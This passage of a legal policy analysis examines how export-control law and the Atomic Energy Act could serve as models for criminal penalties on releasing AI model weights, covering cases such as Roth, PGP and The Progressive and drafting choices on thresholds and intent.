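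The Justice Department used this policy when it declined to prosecute the German company Bosch in 2026. Bosch still agreed to a $36 million settlement over microelectronics and automotive software that reached a company on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organizations that Americans may not freely supply. Torres Trade Law also describes a $95 million administrative penalty against Cadence Design Systems over exports of chip design software. Cadence pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, so the same exports can lead to both administrative and criminal penalties.

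An employee can also be prosecuted when the employer is not. Jonathan Soong, who worked for the Universities Space Research Association, exported software that the US Army had developed to a Chinese university on the Entity List. Baker Botts' *Justice Department Declines Prosecution of U.S. Contractor for Export Control Violations* reports that he received 20 months in prison, while prosecutors declined to charge the association because it had disclosed his crimes. An AI laboratory that reported an engineer's leak could hope for the same treatment.

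Government figures show how much larger the civil track has become, but not what share of violations leads to prosecution. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for calendar year 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, in its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. The main count of criminal cases comes from a joint Commerce and Justice Department team that pursues thefts and illegal exports of advanced technology. BIS credits the team with 15 criminal cases in 2024 and 26 since it began work in 2023. These are cases brought, not convictions, and other prosecutors bring export cases too.

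Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, said that too many companies used to see export controls as "a cost of doing business", and that this had changed dramatically under the Trump administration. If he is right, higher fines may be part of the reason.

### Publication takes a file out of the rules

The export regulations' definition of "published" complicates the comparison with model weights. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is "published", and so outside the regulations, once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. The definition expressly includes posting on a public website, and it also covers a manuscript or dataset that a researcher sends to a foreign journal in the hope of publication.

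Export controls produce an odd result for weights. A company that needs a license to send weights to a laboratory in Shanghai can commit a crime by emailing them there without one. But it generally breaks no export rule by posting them on a public website, where that laboratory and everyone else can download them.

A leak is harder to classify. An engineer who posted her employer's weights could argue that they are published because anyone can now download them. A prosecutor could reply that the file was still controlled when she uploaded it to a foreign server, or that the owner's rights still restrict copying. Older guidance gives the engineer some support, although it concerns a scientist's own research paper rather than a stolen file. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a researcher's Energy Department grant requires official clearance before publication. Presenting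 the work without clearance would not bring it under the export regulations, but the researcher could face punishment under other laws.

The exclusion has two exceptions. Some published encryption software remains under the regulations unless its source code meets certain conditions, which sometimes include notifying the government. The regulations also cover files for making guns if someone can load them straight into a 3D printer or other machine. The gun exception, added in 2020, is closer to a possible rule on weights because it covers files that work as soon as someone downloads them and runs them on the right equipment.

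The Commerce Department created the gun exception by regulation, so it might try to add one for weights without a new Act of Congress. It would probably face a lawsuit, since some courts have treated computer code as speech, though Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

### The rise and fall of a control on weights

The Biden administration first controlled model weights in January 2025, through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains that exporters needed a license for every country unless an exception applied. Officials would presume that they should refuse a license, except for 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom.

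The export-control entry for AI model weights excluded published weights, which Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* describes as "freely available to the public". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged at the time that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

Publishing one model could also free other companies' models from the rule. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that the entry did not cover models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a competitor would not need a license to export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26.

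The AI Diffusion Rule set security standards for foreign data centers that wanted easier access to American chips, including keeping controlled weights on dedicated machines and limiting how fast data could leave those machines. AGORA's database copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), adds that the standards do not prevent the "intentional publication" of weights. A developer could therefore choose to publish its weights, but a data center that let a thief take them would still have broken its commitments.

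On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, concluded that the rule remained legally in effect until the department formally rescinded it. A company that exported closed frontier weights without a license or an exception was therefore still breaking the law, despite the announcement.

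That ended on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new regulation mainly about chips, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the regulation also removed entry 4E091.

### Control by letter

While 4E091 went unenforced, officials used a quicker method on Anthropic, an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that particular exports now need a license. The June 2026 letter led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such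 as China and Russia. The firm considers a worldwide license requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

Whether the letter to Anthropic was lawful depends partly on what the company's customers received. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreign user's prompt counts as releasing technology, since the user never sees the weights, but says that access to the weights themselves probably would count. A letter about a plan to send weights abroad would therefore have a stronger legal basis than the one Anthropic received.

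On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Three days later the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions, and on June 30 it withdrew the license requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Anyone who willfully ignored a valid letter of this kind could face up to 20 years in prison, because the 2018 Act covers orders as well as regulations. The letter would also help prosecutors prove willfulness, since the recipient could hardly claim ignorance of the requirement. Officials can thus attach a criminal penalty to a single company's model in a day, without a new statute or public debate. But such a letter probably could not stop the company from publishing its weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay identifies the published-information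 exclusion as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the requirement.

Later plans also focused on closed models. AFP's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) cited an Axios report that a planned government review before release would apply only to closed models. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the administration had still not published its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

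As of early December 2026, the control list has no separate entry for AI weights. Some exports of unlisted software still need a license, such as those to embargoed countries or companies on the Entity List, so a private sale of weights to one of those companies could be a crime. A company that publishes its own weights generally needs no export license.

### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

The U.S. government's investigation of Phil Zimmermann shows how hard it can be to prosecute someone under export law for giving software away to the public. In 1991 Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email so strongly that even governments would struggle to read it. Others posted it on American computer networks, and copies soon reached other countries.

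In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a license was a crime under the Arms Export Control Act, with a maximum of ten years in prison. Federal agents opened a criminal investigation in 1993 of Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. Prosecutors closed it in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. To convict him, they would have had to prove that he knew the export was illegal and that he was responsible for it, although other people had posted the program on networks inside the United States.

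The investigation did not stop PGP from spreading. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the government did not restrict exports of printed books as it did software exports. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them. The government moved most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's control in 1996 and allowed much wider publication from 2000.

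Zimmermann's case is weaker evidence about frontier weights than it may seem. Programmers abroad already knew the mathematics behind PGP and could write similar software, so controlling his version protected little. Very few organizations can train a frontier model, so controlling weights might delay the spread of the capability for longer. But once weights are published, a prosecution could not recall them, just as the investigation could not recall PGP.

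### Professor John Reece Roth

John Reece Roth, by contrast, went to prison for sharing data with a few people. He was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee who worked on a US Air Force project to steer drones using plasma, an electrically charged gas. He let two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, work with the project's technical data, and he took project files on a trip to China in 2006.

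A jury convicted John Reece Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and violating the Arms Export Control Act. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison, which he began serving in 2012, when he was in his seventies.

The students received much of the data in Tennessee, but the law treated this as an export because sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as sending it to that person's home country. Commerce Department rules have a similar "deemed export" principle. The June 2026 directive applied it to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, until the letter of June 26 exempted them. During those two weeks, a manager who knowingly gave such an employee the Mythos 5 weights without a license could have risked a prosecution much like Roth's.

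Roth argued on appeal that the jury should have had to find that he knew his data was on the government's list of controlled military items. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2011, holding that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew which rule he was breaking. The evidence included a warning from the university's export-control officer before his trip to China.

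This version of willfulness would suit a crime of releasing weights. It would protect an engineer who had no idea that a file needed a license, but not one who ignored the company lawyer and later said she had never read the regulation. A researcher who suspects that a rule might apply and chooses not to ask is a harder case that falls between these two.

Roth's case is also a poor precedent for punishing publication. He had not published the controlled data in a journal, and his research contract limited what he could do with it. If the information had already been lawfully public, his students could have read it in a library.

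### Senator Hawley's bill

Senator Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The bill, which has not become law, would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology and exports of American AI technology to China, and barred Americans from helping to develop AI there. Tech.co's *No, Using DeepSeek Won't Land You in Jail… Yet* (2025) reports that the bill took its prison terms for individuals from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and would have let courts fine companies up to $100 million.

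Critics objected to the bill's effect on ordinary users. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, and 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* concluded that anyone who knowingly downloaded them could face up to 20 years in prison. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned of "potentially ruinous penalties for AI researchers and users alike". Tech.co suggested that even typing a prompt into DeepSeek's chatbot might count as helping to develop Chinese AI, though it thought prosecutors were unlikely to pursue ordinary users.

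The critics' reading depends on the bill covering published files, which the ordinary export rules mostly exempt. The bill took its penalties from a law with that exemption, but this didn't make the exemption apply to the bill. Without an exemption for published models, the ban on exports might also have covered an American company that put its weights on a public website, since people in China could download them.

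A willfulness requirement would have been a weak safeguard for users. It protects people who don't know that their conduct is illegal, but a ban on a famous model would be widely reported, so many people who downloaded it would know about the ban. A bill on weights therefore needs to specify whether it punishes the person who first publishes a file or everyone who copies it afterward.

### What would carry over to weights

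Licensing would carry over easily to weight releases, and it would close the gap in S. 5616 that let a company avoid the criminal clause by never contacting the regulator. Under the 2018 Act, a company must get any required license whether or not officials have contacted it. If its executives knew they needed a license and published without applying, their emails could prove willfulness. Publishing after a license refusal would be even clearer evidence.

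The two-track structure would also be useful because it lets the government fine a company that publishes weights through carelessness and reserve prison for people who knew they were breaking the law. But legislators would have to define what counts as a single violation. The theoretical maximum penalty would be $374,000 if the whole release counted once, and more than $1 trillion if each of three million downloads counted separately.

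The civil procedure might also need to change, because the Commerce Department imposes export penalties without a jury. In *Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court gave foreign commerce as an example of a matter that agencies may decide without a jury. A penalty for publishing a file inside the United States would fit that exception less clearly.

The 2018 Act also makes it unlawful to buy, store or transfer an item while knowing that someone has exported it illegally or is about to. A similar clause for weights could cover a broker who buys a leaked model or a website owner who knowingly hosts it. But if the clause applied to everyone who downloads a popular file, it would raise the same objections as Hawley's bill.

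A law modeled on export controls would have to drop the exclusion for published information, at least for the weights it covered. Export controls mainly restrict who can receive something, and they usually stop applying once everyone can have it. A ban on releasing weights would apply to making them available to everyone. The exceptions to the exclusion for encryption and gun files are therefore closer precedents than the thousands of ordinary export cases about chips and machine parts.

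The law would also need to apply when the recipient is not foreign. An engineer who sells weights to an American citizen in Ohio has not exported them, even if the buyer wants to use them for a cyberattack. A new crime limited to foreign recipients would leave that sale to trade-secret law and would not cover an owner that gave its weights only to Americans.

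## Nuclear-secrets crimes as a model

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further than the export rules. Under the Act, it can be a crime to share certain nuclear information with anyone, including another American, even for a person who worked the information out herself. No other US criminal law comes as close to punishing a company for publishing a model it built.

### Secret from the moment it exists

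Congress called the protected information "Restricted Data". The term covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies it.

Most government secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that anything meeting the definition of Restricted Data is instead classified from the moment it exists, which officials call being "born classified". This applies even if the government neither owns the information nor paid for it. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home may keep her notes, but she could commit a crime by showing them to a friend.

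The rule dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress passed months after news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research. The first draft would have restricted only technical know-how and left basic science free. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), senators dropped that distinction and put both into one category. Legislators would have an easier job with AI, because a weights file is a definite object that they could restrict without restricting research papers.

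Officials have since softened the rule for private work. Under a 1998 regulation, only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can classify information that a private person produced, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a laser process for separating isotopes.

If a law on weights followed the 1946 rule, a model would become restricted as soon as it met the legal definition, and the developer would need the government's consent to publish it. If the law followed the 1998 regulation, an official would have to examine the model first, and the developer might publish it before the official had finished.

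### What each state of mind costs

Congress graded the offenses by what the accused intended or had reason to expect.

| Offense | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data, section 2274(a) | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison; $100,000 fine |
| Communicating Restricted Data, section 2274(b) | Reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | 10 years; $50,000 fine |
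| Acquiring Restricted Data, section 2275 | The same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison; $100,000 fine |
| Removing, altering or destroying documents or equipment that contain it, section 2276 | The same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison; $20,000 fine |
| Disclosure by current or former officials, contractors or licensees to an unauthorized person, section 2277 | Knowing disclosure, with at least reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorized | $12,500 fine; no prison |

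Until 1969 the penalty for the gravest offenses could be death, as the notes to the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* record.

The ten-year offense would be the closest model for releasing weights, since few people who publish a model want to hurt anyone. The state of mind it requires is easier to prove than the willfulness that export prosecutors must show. Suppose an engineer posts a model's weights hoping to help science, despite having test results that show the model can help people make a biological weapon. She could argue that she meant no harm and did not know the release was illegal, but under the offense's wording, neither argument would be a complete defense.

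Legislators could not simply copy the harm in the nuclear-secrets offense, which includes giving a foreign nation an advantage. Almost any release of weights does that, because published weights help hospitals in Canada and startups in France, and the developer has reason to know it. A crime of releasing weights would need a narrower harm, such as mass casualties.

The lightest nuclear-secrets offense may be the most useful one to copy. A contractor who knowingly gives Restricted Data to an unauthorized colleague, with no reason to expect that this will harm the country or help a foreign one, can only be fined. A law on weights could likewise fine an engineer who shared a file with a friend at a university and reserve prison for one who had reason to expect a catastrophe.

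Unlawful work on nuclear weapons, such as building one, is a separate crime from disclosing nuclear secrets. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders invoked the weapons crime for the superintelligence bill's 20-year maximum. If Congress followed the nuclear pattern more closely, training a forbidden model and publishing its weights would be different offenses, and someone who published without intending harm would face at most ten years.

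### The hydrogen bomb article

The government has only once won a months-long court order against a publication under the Atomic Energy Act, in *United States v. The Progressive*. That case is the closest American courts have come to deciding whether the state can punish someone for publishing dangerous information that a private citizen put together.

Howard Morland was a freelance writer with an economics degree, a few college science courses and no security clearance. Over about six months, he figured out how a hydrogen bomb works by studying published material and, with the Energy Department's permission, visiting weapons plants and interviewing employees. He was writing for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, whose editors thought official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security.

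On February 27, 1979, the managing editor sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials told the editors that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them so the magazine could print the rest. The editors refused, and the government sued. It relied on the ten-year offense and a section of the Act that lets a court stop a violation before it happens.

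The magazine argued that Morland had used public information. A physicist supporting the magazine swore that any competent colleague could derive the design from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate, swore for the government that the main ideas in Morland's article did not appear in the public literature.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren sided with Bethe and on March 26 barred the magazine from publishing the restricted parts. He could not find some of the article's ideas in public sources. He added that even where the facts were public, recognizing the relevant ones and putting them together took skill. A similar argument would apply to language models, which learn largely from public text but can answer questions that no single document answers.

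Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, at a time when only five countries had one. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work takes a large industry and many scientists. He also reasoned that if he wrongly stopped the article, a later court could repair the damage to press freedom, but if he wrongly allowed it, he might open the way to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

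Warren did not estimate how likely the second mistake was to have that result. A judge who compares only the worst outcomes can justify suppressing almost anything that could conceivably lead to a catastrophe. A court that reasoned this way about model weights would rarely let a frontier developer publish them.

### How the government lost its secret

The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government said it had declassified them by accident, and Warren refused to lift the injunction.

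On August 27 Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent three members of Congress and several newspapers a letter that disclosed much the same information as Morland's article. The government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that was about to print it. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on September 16, and the next day the Justice Department dropped its case because the information was already public. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on October 1 without an opinion. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. A year later the government announced that it would prosecute nobody, and the magazine had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs.

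The lawsuit itself confirmed to foreign readers that Morland was right, because the defense secretary swore that the article correctly described, in general, how the weapon worked. The House Committee on Government Operations called the release of this statement, and of another by a weapons expert, a serious breach of security. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, who later wrote *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), asked a senator to investigate the release, and officials classified their letter. A trial over leaked weights would do less damage of this kind, because anyone with the file can run it and see what it does.

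Because the case ended early, no appeals court reviewed Warren's view that the Act covered publishing in a magazine, or decided whether Congress can make information secret from the moment a private person creates it. Warren ruled only on whether to stop an article in advance, not on whether the government could imprison an editor afterward. American courts have traditionally been more suspicious of advance bans than of later punishment, so a criminal law against unauthorized release of weights might survive where an injunction would not, though later free speech rulings complicate the question.

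The Act has influenced people without trials. Quist knew of no other lawsuit against a private party who refused to keep Restricted Data secret, because others had complied when officials asked. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article by Bethe about the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped researching centrifuges for enriching uranium. At a House hearing in 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey asked an Energy Department lawyer whether the threat of the law was a stronger weapon than the law itself, and the lawyer said this might very well be true.

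An AI company with investors and government customers would probably comply too. The threat would have less effect on a campaigner who wants to challenge the law, as *The Progressive*'s editors did, or on a stranger who already has a copy.

### Weights compared with bomb designs

Two technology investors argued over the comparison in March 2024. Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, asked whether anyone would open-source the Manhattan Project. Marc Andreessen, whose firm had invested in Mistral, replied that a laboratory that believed the comparison would need armed guards, strict vetting and constant surveillance of its staff, and that OpenAI had none of these. His reply shows that AI companies did not behave as if they held nuclear secrets, but it could equally be an argument for better security.

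The comparison came up again with the superintelligence bill, which Gizmodo said would make such systems "as legally taboo as enriched uranium". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had argued in an essay the month before that the safest course with superintelligence was to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it", a policy few people would support for hydrogen bombs. His advice makes sense only if AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it does.

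The comparison works best for irreversible spread, because nobody can recall released weights or a published bomb design. Keeping a secret for even a few years can matter. In 1940, physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

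Secrecy of this kind can only delay other countries. The Senate committee behind the 1946 Act admitted that other nations could and would discover the same secrets. Secrecy can even draw attention to what is being hidden. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that well-known scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to build one. A government that banned the release of one particular model would likewise show foreign spies which weights were worth stealing.

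Catastrophic misuse is a weaker point of comparison. The effect of a hydrogen bomb on a city is well known, but experts still disagree about how much a published model would add to what terrorists can already do. Evidence from newer models may settle that disagreement. Until then, a ten-year sentence for releasing weights would rest on a forecast of harm, whereas Warren was mainly uncertain about whether the article would speed up another country's program.

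Warren also thought the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details, and the government asked the magazine to delete only those details. Dangerous abilities are harder to delete from a model's weights, because the abilities that help a bioterrorist overlap with those that help a vaccine researcher, and they are not stored in any single part of the file. Developers can do more before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data and found that the model resisted long attempts to teach it the missing knowledge. If this works for larger models, a law could punish the release of models with dangerous abilities and allow the release of filtered versions.

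Critics of the comparison can point out that programmers, hospitals and universities lawfully run open models every day, while almost nobody outside a weapons program needs a bomb design. Even nuclear secrecy loosened when civilian demand grew. By 1953 American companies wanted to build power reactors, and the 1954 Act let the government release information that could be published "without undue risk", a looser test than before. The government declassified a great deal over the following years.

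Governments could relax secrecy because they could control nuclear materials instead. The House committee concluded that the 1968 nonproliferation treaty was in effect an admission that knowledge of atomic bombs was already public, and that the treaty controlled the materials instead. A country with a correct design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are expensive to make and hard to hide. Since Morland's article appeared, only India and North Korea have claimed a first hydrogen bomb test, and no public evidence links their programs to the article. The scarcity of materials probably did more to prevent proliferation than Warren's injunction could have.

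A weights file is much closer to a finished product than Morland's article was. Anyone with suitable computers can run it immediately, and a hacker who uses it to attack a hospital's network needs little else. For cyberattacks, this difference is a reason to control weights more strictly than bomb designs. Biological weapons are more like nuclear ones, because a person with the model's advice would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared controls on AI chips with controls on fissile material. Chip controls can help limit who trains a frontier model, but running one takes far fewer chips, so a government that lost control of the weights could not rely on chip controls as it has relied on controls on uranium.

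Private ownership is another difference. In 1946 the government owned nearly all American nuclear technology and employed or funded most of the people who understood it. Private companies pay to train frontier models and hire whom they like. The Act shows that Congress can restrict private work anyway, but it lets inventors ask for compensation, as does a related law that lets the government keep patent applications secret. The House committee found that the right to compensation under the second law was "more illusory than real". An AI company that could not publish its weights could still sell access to the model, so it would lose less than an inventor whose only customer was the government. A company whose whole business depended on open models could lose nearly everything.

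The comparison is weakest when similar models are already public. Under the 1954 Act, information can remain Restricted Data even after newspapers print it. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for the press, told the House committee that this was senseless because nobody can turn public material back into a secret. The Justice Department took much the same view when it dropped its case the day after Hansen's letter appeared.

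A criminal ban on releasing weights would run into this problem more often, since several companies in different countries are building similar models. The 1954 Act requires officials to review Restricted Data continuously to decide what they can safely declassify. Congress could go further for weights and let each restriction lapse after a year unless the regulator showed that no comparable model was public. Prosecutors could still charge someone who released the weights while they were restricted, but not someone who shared them after the restriction lapsed.

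## Drafting the offence: thresholds, knowledge and free speech

Legislators who want to imprison people for releasing model weights have to define the crime clearly enough that prosecutors can prove it and engineers can recognize it before they act. They could punish people who defy an order about a particular model, as S. 5616 would have done, or people who act without a permit or against its terms, as the Center for AI Policy proposed in 2024. They could also make it a crime to publish the weights of any model above a threshold, such as 10^26 training operations. The same upload can be a crime under one design but not another.

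Suppose a university research group downloads an openly published model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The group fine-tunes it to answer farmers' questions about crop diseases, using another 10^21 operations, or 1/200,000 of the original computation. It then posts the new weights on a public website without contacting a regulator.

### Defying an order

S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill, would treat the group as a developer because its definition includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. Since the group deployed the model without the required evaluation and notice, it could owe a civil fine. Its members could go to prison only if the Commerce Department's review office had already prohibited the model.

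To win a conviction, prosecutors would need to prove that the office had prohibited the model and that the accused knowingly deployed it. This would be easy if the accused had applied for permission, because the office must tell an applicant about a prohibition within five days of finishing its review and explain its reasons.

The ban applies to everyone, but the bill does not require the office to tell anyone else about it. Suppose the developer published the model during its review, and the office prohibited it a month later. A university group that had downloaded the file from a public website might never hear about the order. The bill punishes a person who "knowingly deployed" a model in violation of the ban, but it is not clear whether that person must know about the ban or only that they were deploying the model.

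Courts usually resolve this kind of doubt in favor of the accused. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), a man whose student visa had ended fired guns at a shooting range. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew he was in the country unlawfully, because that status made it a crime for him to have a gun. By the same reasoning, prosecutors would have to prove that the university group knew about the order. A public register of prohibited models would give people fair warning and make their knowledge easier to prove.

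S. 5616 also does not settle whether an order against a model covers altered copies of it. If an altered copy counts as a new model, anyone could escape the order with a few minutes of extra training. If it counts as the same model, the group could commit a felony by posting its crop-disease version. Drafters could extend each order to copies that keep the abilities that led to it, but prosecutors would then need to test the copy and show that the accused knew what it could do.

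### Acting without a permit

Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* reviews the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, which would initially place no restrictions on models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations. Above that threshold, developers would have to register their training plans and test each model every month. They would need permits only for "high-concern" systems, meaning those at or very near the frontier or with an ability that could pose a major security risk. A developer would need separate permits for hardware, training, holding the weights and deployment, and would have to reapply after substantially changing the model.

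The university group therefore can't tell from the number of training operations whether it needs a permit. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been among the largest in the world when the Center published its bill, but by late 2026 companies had released much more capable ones. The group would have to judge how close its model was to the frontier, or ask whether it needed a permit.

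If the model did need permits, improving it without one would be a misdemeanor, but training it after being refused a permit would be a felony. It would also be a felony to knowingly lie in an application, knowingly break a permit's conditions, or ignore an emergency order that one had the power to obey. The regulator's letters would usually be the prosecutors' best evidence.

Mowshowitz criticized this ordering. He did not see why someone who knowingly improved a frontier model without a permit should face only a light penalty. A developer who meant to go ahead whatever the regulator decided would risk a year in prison by not applying, but at least ten years by applying and being refused. The Center may have reasoned that a developer who has been refused a permit must know that one is required, while some who never apply don't know. Drafters could avoid the problem as export-control law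 does, by making it a felony to go ahead without a permit while knowing that one was required, whether or not the person had applied.

A developer who wants to publish weights might not be able to get a permit. Officials would judge a deployment application partly on the developer's plans to monitor the system, shut it down and limit risky modifications, all of which are nearly impossible once strangers have the file. By Mowshowitz's count, an open model would fail five of the eight deployment criteria outright. The bill told officials to consider the benefits of openness and to avoid automatic refusals, but he could not see how a high-concern model with open weights could pass. For such models, the permit offence would come close to a ban on publication.

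The university group might avoid the rules by filing a form of less than two pages for specialized systems, such as those for fraud detection and weather forecasting. Mowshowitz thought eligibility should depend mostly on what a system can do rather than on its developer's intended use. Anyone who downloads the crop-disease model, for example, also gets the general abilities of the original. The revised bill from the Center for AI Policy (2025) would probably not cover the group, because it exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. However, regulators might ask whether the original developer's spending counts.

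### Publishing anything above a threshold

Under a simple threshold offense, the university group would be guilty as soon as it posted the file, even if the original model had been public for a year. Prosecutors would have to prove the upload and the number of training operations. No official would need to examine the model beforehand, so a company could not escape liability by avoiding the regulator or by publishing during a review. But the offense would also punish people who released harmless models.

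The closest enacted law is a 2018 New Jersey statute that makes it a crime to distribute certain digital files that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, if the recipient is in the state and is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. Distributing the file is a crime even if nobody prints the gun.

A numerical threshold may not give clear warning to someone who downloads a model, because they may not know how much computation went into it. Many developers keep the figure secret, so outsiders can only estimate it. The law also has to say whose computation counts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the total includes the original training run and any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This stops a company from splitting one training run between two firms to stay under the threshold. In a criminal law,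 the same rule could make the university group liable for a model to which it had contributed almost nothing.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, by contrast, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The university group would have to use nearly 7 × 10^25 operations to reach that threshold. A criminal law could exempt small modifications in the same way, as long as it separately covered anyone who knowingly posted an altered copy of a leaked model.

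Thresholds also go out of date. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in comments on a draft California report that a computing threshold can end up covering large models that turn out to be manageable while missing smaller ones that better algorithms or distillation have made dangerous. An outdated threshold is more harmful in a criminal law than in a reporting rule, because prosecutors could charge people for releasing an ordinary model. Congress can let officials adjust the boundaries of a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs without further legislation.

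| | Defying an order | Acting without or against a permit | Publishing above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prosecutors must prove | An order against the model, and a knowing release | That the model needed a permit, and that the person lacked one or broke its terms | The training computation and the release |
| How a person could know beforehand | A notice from the regulator | By judging the model's abilities, or by asking | By finding out the training computation |
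| Result for the university group | Civil fine, unless the office had prohibited the model | Possibly a misdemeanor; a felony if it trained after a refusal | Guilty |
| Main weakness | A company can publish before any order | Silence costs less than defiance | It covers harmless models |

### What the accused must have known

Each design could require a different state of mind, and that choice matters as much as the threshold. Suppose prosecutors charge the leader of the university group with the threshold offence.

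Under strict liability, prosecutors would not have to prove that a defendant knew anything about the model's size. If the original developer had announced a figure of 8 × 10^25 operations and she had believed it, she would still be guilty if the true figure was over the threshold. Courts accept strict liability mainly for "public welfare" offenses such as selling contaminated food, where the penalties are usually small. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man owned a rifle that could fire automatically and said he didn't know it could. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew, partly because he faced up to ten years in prison. A court would probably also require proof of knowledge for a weights felony unless Congress clearly ruled this out.

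A person is reckless if she is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it. The group leader would be reckless if she had read an outside estimate that the model was probably above the threshold and posted the model without checking. The Center for AI Policy's bill applied this standard to one misdemeanor, failing to meet the permit requirements.

If the law required knowledge, prosecutors would have to show that the leader knew the model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. They usually would not have to show that she knew publishing it was illegal. Someone who strongly suspects the truth and deliberately avoids learning it can also count as knowing, so the leader could not protect herself by asking a friend at the company to keep the figure from her.

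Willfulness usually also requires knowledge that the act is unlawful, as in the export cases. An engineer at a large AI company would find it hard to plead ignorance of a well-known law, but a graduate student who had never dealt with AI regulation might do so truthfully.

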